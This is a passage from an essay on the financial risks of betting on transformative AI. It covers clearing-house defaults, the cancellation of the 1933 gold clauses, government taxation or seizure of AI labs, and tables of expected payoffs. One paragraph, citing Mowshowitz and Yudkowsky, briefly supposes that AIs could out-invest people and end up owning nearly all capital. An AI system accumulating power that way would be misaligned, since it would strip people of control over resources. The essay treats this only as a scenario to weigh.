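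Even so, the OCC could probably cope if the index rose steadily. An index that triples in six months gains only about 0.9% a day on average. The OCC demands more margin as the index rises, and can close a seller's position as soon as the seller stops paying, while the unpaid loss is still small.

A jump is more dangerous. If the index rose by 30% overnight, the same call would go from $448 to about $1,490, even with no change in implied volatility. The seller would owe another $104,000 per contract before anyone could close the position. If sellers of 100,000 such contracts had no hedge and defaulted, the loss before counting their margin would be about $10 billion, half the default fund. Losses on short-dated options, which are far more numerous, would add to this. The index's largest one-day rise was about 17%, in March 1933, when the stock exchange reopened after the government had closed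 the banks.

Clearing houses failed in Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987. In Hong Kong, share prices crashed and buyers of index futures couldn't cover their losses, so the exchange closed for four days while the government and banks arranged a rescue. Traders who had bet on the crash depended on the rescue to get paid.

The bettor's own broker can also fail. US investor protection then covers up to $500,000 of missing securities per customer, much less than the $2.35 million that $100,000 of calls paid in the earlier fast-transition example. A bettor with a large gain can split it among several brokers.

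Without a clearing house, the bettor depends on a single debtor, such as the optimist's counterparty in an end-of-the-world bet or the seller of a long-dated swap on chip rents. Even a solvent debtor may fight a very large claim in court.

### Gold clauses

In the early twentieth century, many American bonds promised repayment in gold coin or its equivalent. These gold clauses protected lenders against a fall in the dollar's value. When Roosevelt took office in March 1933, an ounce of gold was worth $20.67. In April he ordered people to hand over most of their gold at that price, and in June Congress voided the gold clauses in public and private contracts, including existing ones. In January 1934 he raised the price to $35.

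A lender with a $10,000 bond had therefore won the bet, since the promised gold was now worth $16,931. John Perry, who owned such a government bond, sued for that amount. In February 1935 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress could void the clauses in private contracts. In Perry's case, it held that the government had no right to break its own promise, but awarded him nothing. The court reasoned that he couldn't legally have kept the gold or sold it abroad, so he hadn't shown a loss. Congress soon barred most further lawsuits.

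Enforcing the gold clauses would have raised many debts by 69% during a depression. A bet on AI could run into the same problem, because a government has a strong reason to cancel a contract if paying it would bankrupt banks, power companies or ordinary borrowers. A few people with winning call options are less of a problem for a government than millions of people with claims on firms that can't pay.

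### What governments could take from AI investors

The US government already has considerable power over AI companies. Under the Defense Production Act, it can make a company put defence orders first. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of Claude. In June, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) described the government's ability to shut the company down as a problem for investors in its listing.

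Anthropic told investors much the same in its IPO filing. It warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" in response to its views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*) and said its technology could pose existential risks to humanity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section is almost 70,000 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Companies list even unlikely dangers, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of how likely the dangers are.

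If the US government seized a lab outright, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners fairly. The owners would probably keep most of the gains already in the price but lose any later ones, which are the gains a bettor with a short timeline is waiting for. The government doesn't have to compensate anyone for taxes, and during the Second World War it taxed what it considered excess profits at up to 95%.

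Politicians of both parties want the public to own part of the labs. In June 2026, President Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times (2026), *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*). The next month, OpenAI's Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies give 5% of their shares to a public fund (Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Senator Bernie Sanders goes much further, with a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies (Cappelletti (2026), *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*). He expects the tax to create a fund of nearly $7 trillion, which implies that the companies it covers are worth about $14 trillion.

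Such a tax could hurt the owner of a call option more than a shareholder, even if the option itself isn't taxed. Suppose the taxed companies make up a third of the S&P 500, and the tax halves the value of their existing shares. The index would fall by a sixth, from 14,000 to 11,667, and the payoff of a call with a strike of 10,000 would fall by 58%, from $4,000 to $1,667.

The Sanders bill would have to get past a president who has so far talked only about taking stakes. It also has opponents outside Congress, including the R Street Institute (*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But support for taxing AI's owners would probably grow if AI put most people out of work.

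### OpenAI's warning

OpenAI used to begin its investor paperwork with warnings in large purple boxes, as it explained when it first took outside investment (OpenAI, 2019). According to NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?*, one warning was that it may be hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI also advised investors to think of their money as a kind of donation.

Despite the warning, SoftBank led a funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, NDTV reports. Investors may have thought the warning was a formality, or that OpenAI would make them rich long before money lost its purpose. OpenAI's *Our structure*, which describes the company since its 2025 reorganisation, contains no such warning.

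Extinction would make every bet worthless. In a world of abundance, money would still buy things, but someone who already lived comfortably might not care much about having more.

### Could capital owners end up with nearly everything?

Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that money could matter more after the transition than before it. Today, capital and labour depend on each other. If a workshop buys more hammers but hires nobody, the extra hammers are of little use, while each worker becomes more valuable. Partly for this reason, owners of capital have received only 20 to 40% of income in rich countries, and workers the rest.

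Robots that can do every job would remove this limit. New robots could operate the new equipment, so capital would stay useful as it multiplied, and nearly all income would go to the owners of capital. People without capital could no longer work their way up. Those who saved more or earned higher returns would keep pulling further ahead. For example, if two people each start with $1 million and earn 30% a year, and one reinvests all the earnings while the other reinvests two-thirds, the first has about five times as much after 20 years.

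Trammell and Patel therefore tell anyone who wants a meaningful share of future wealth to accumulate capital early, get into private AI companies and take unusual risks, though they warn that "you will probably go bust". This advice supports betting on AI and keeping the proceeds invested. However, they distinguish owning capital from betting on its price. Dividends should rise after full automation, but share prices may not, because interest rates could also rise. That favours someone who owns shares and can wait for dividends over someone whose call options expire.

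They recommend heavy, progressive taxes on capital. Redistribution should become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to reward people for working hard. But owners could move their capital quickly. If capital grows by 5% a year and an investor puts all new investment in a low-tax country, that country will hold twice as much of the investor's capital as a high-tax one after around a decade. With growth of 100% a year, this takes no more than a year. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) adds that owners would have reason to lobby for public payments that grow more slowly than their own income.

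Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects its assumptions. The argument holds only if people stay in control of AI, remain the main owners of capital, and have their property rights enforced however large their fortunes become. If AIs can own property, Mowshowitz expects them to out-invest people and end up with nearly all of it. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares a legal claim against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. If voters stay in charge, Mowshowitz expects them to tax the largest fortunes heavily or confiscate them.

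Both sides have some historical support. American and British shareholders kept their property through two world wars and the Depression, but Russian shareholders lost theirs after 1917, as did Chinese shareholders after 1949. The new rulers in Russia and China owed shareholders nothing and didn't need their cooperation. An AI that no longer needed people, or a small group that controlled such an AI, would be in the same position. The critics therefore have the stronger case if people lose control, but the outcome Trammell and Patel describe is a real possibility if existing governments survive and choose not to redistribute much.

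*My simple AGI investment & insurance strategy* takes a similar view. It says wealth would matter enormously after the transition if fairly simple methods were enough to align AI, humanity's successors respected existing property rights, and there was little redistribution. It doubts that all three conditions will hold, but considers the potential gain large enough to prepare for. If each condition independently had a 50% chance, the probability of all three would be 12.5%.

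### A fifty-fold payoff after everything that can go wrong

Suppose a bettor's call options will reach 50 times their cost if held until after the transition, but could be sold for 20 times their cost while the economy still works much as it does today. The probabilities below are guesses, and each assumes that everything in the rows above it went well. The usefulness of a dollar corresponds to m in the hedger's formula.

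| | Hold until after the transition | Sell before it |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff on paper, as a multiple of the stake | 50 | 20 |
| The market is open | 95% | 99% |
| The trade stands | 98% | 99% |
| The debtor can pay | 90% | 98% |
| The government lets the bettor keep it | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of collecting | 59% | 86% |
| Average amount collected | 29.3 | 17.3 |
| Usefulness of a dollar compared with today | 0.5 | 1 |
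| Value in today's terms | 14.7 | 17.3 |

The early sale is worth more, even though it gives up 60% of the paper gain and even if the bettor is certain the price will keep rising. Holding is better only if a dollar after the transition is at least 59% as useful as a dollar today.

These risks also change how likely a win must be for the bet to be worth making. A 50-fold payoff, if collected in full, breaks even at a 2% chance of winning. If the bettor collects an average of 29.3 times the stake, the break-even probability rises to 3.4% when a dollar is as useful as it is today, 6.6% when it is half as useful and 26% when it is a tenth as useful. For a worker who has lost a salary and values each dollar three times as much, it is 1.2%.

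Multiplying the average share of winnings a bettor keeps by the average usefulness of a dollar can understate what a bet is worth, because governments that take more from winners may also do more for everyone else. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, the government takes 80% of the winnings but supports everyone so well that an extra dollar is only 0.2 times as useful as it is today. In the other, it takes 20% and offers little support, so a dollar is three times as useful. On average, the bettor keeps half the winnings and a dollar is 1.6 times as useful, which suggests that each dollar won is worth 80 cents in today's terms. The correct average is $1.22, because the bettor keeps most of the money in the future where it is more useful. The prospect of heavy taxes is therefore a weaker objection to betting as insurance than to betting for profit.

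### Getting paid before the transition

The positions depend on different people and institutions.

| Position | Who has to pay or cooperate | How the government could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Short position in bonds | Broker or clearing house | Buy bonds or restrict short selling |
| Calls on an index | Broker and clearing house | Tax the gain or the companies in the index |
| Listed shares | A buyer, or the company through dividends | Tax or take over the company |
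| Private stake in a lab | The lab, a buyer and any investment vehicle | Tax or take over the lab |
| Chips | Customers and the data centre | Requisition them or restrict their use |
| AGI event contract | The exchange | Close the market or void the contract |
| Prepaid bet on the end of the world | Nobody, for the pessimist | Little, once the pessimist has the money |

If an investor borrows to make the bet, the lender can close the position early, as happened with the margin calls of July 2026. Selling a private stake may also require the lab's consent, which can take too long to get in an emergency. Chips are unusual because their owner could use them even if nobody rented them, although a small owner would still need the data centre to keep them running.

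The pessimist in a prepaid bet has no trouble collecting because the other side pays up front. An owner of calls or shares can get some of the same protection by selling in stages. Suppose a bettor puts $100,000 into calls and sells a quarter of the remaining position each time the price doubles. If the price eventually reaches 50 times the original cost, the bettor will have collected about $659,000 and still hold calls worth about $1.19 million. Selling everything at the top would have brought in $5 million. The bettor gives up more than $3 million on paper, but a later market closure, default or confiscation of the calls can't take away the $659,000 already collected.

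Cash in a bank still depends on the government and on the value of money. Someone who fears losing a job can use the proceeds to pay off a mortgage, which removes a monthly bill whatever happens to the dollar. A donor who wants to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe has to sell early enough for an organisation to hire people and for their work to have an effect. If that takes two years, a payoff one month before the transition is almost useless for that purpose, even if the exchange pays in full.
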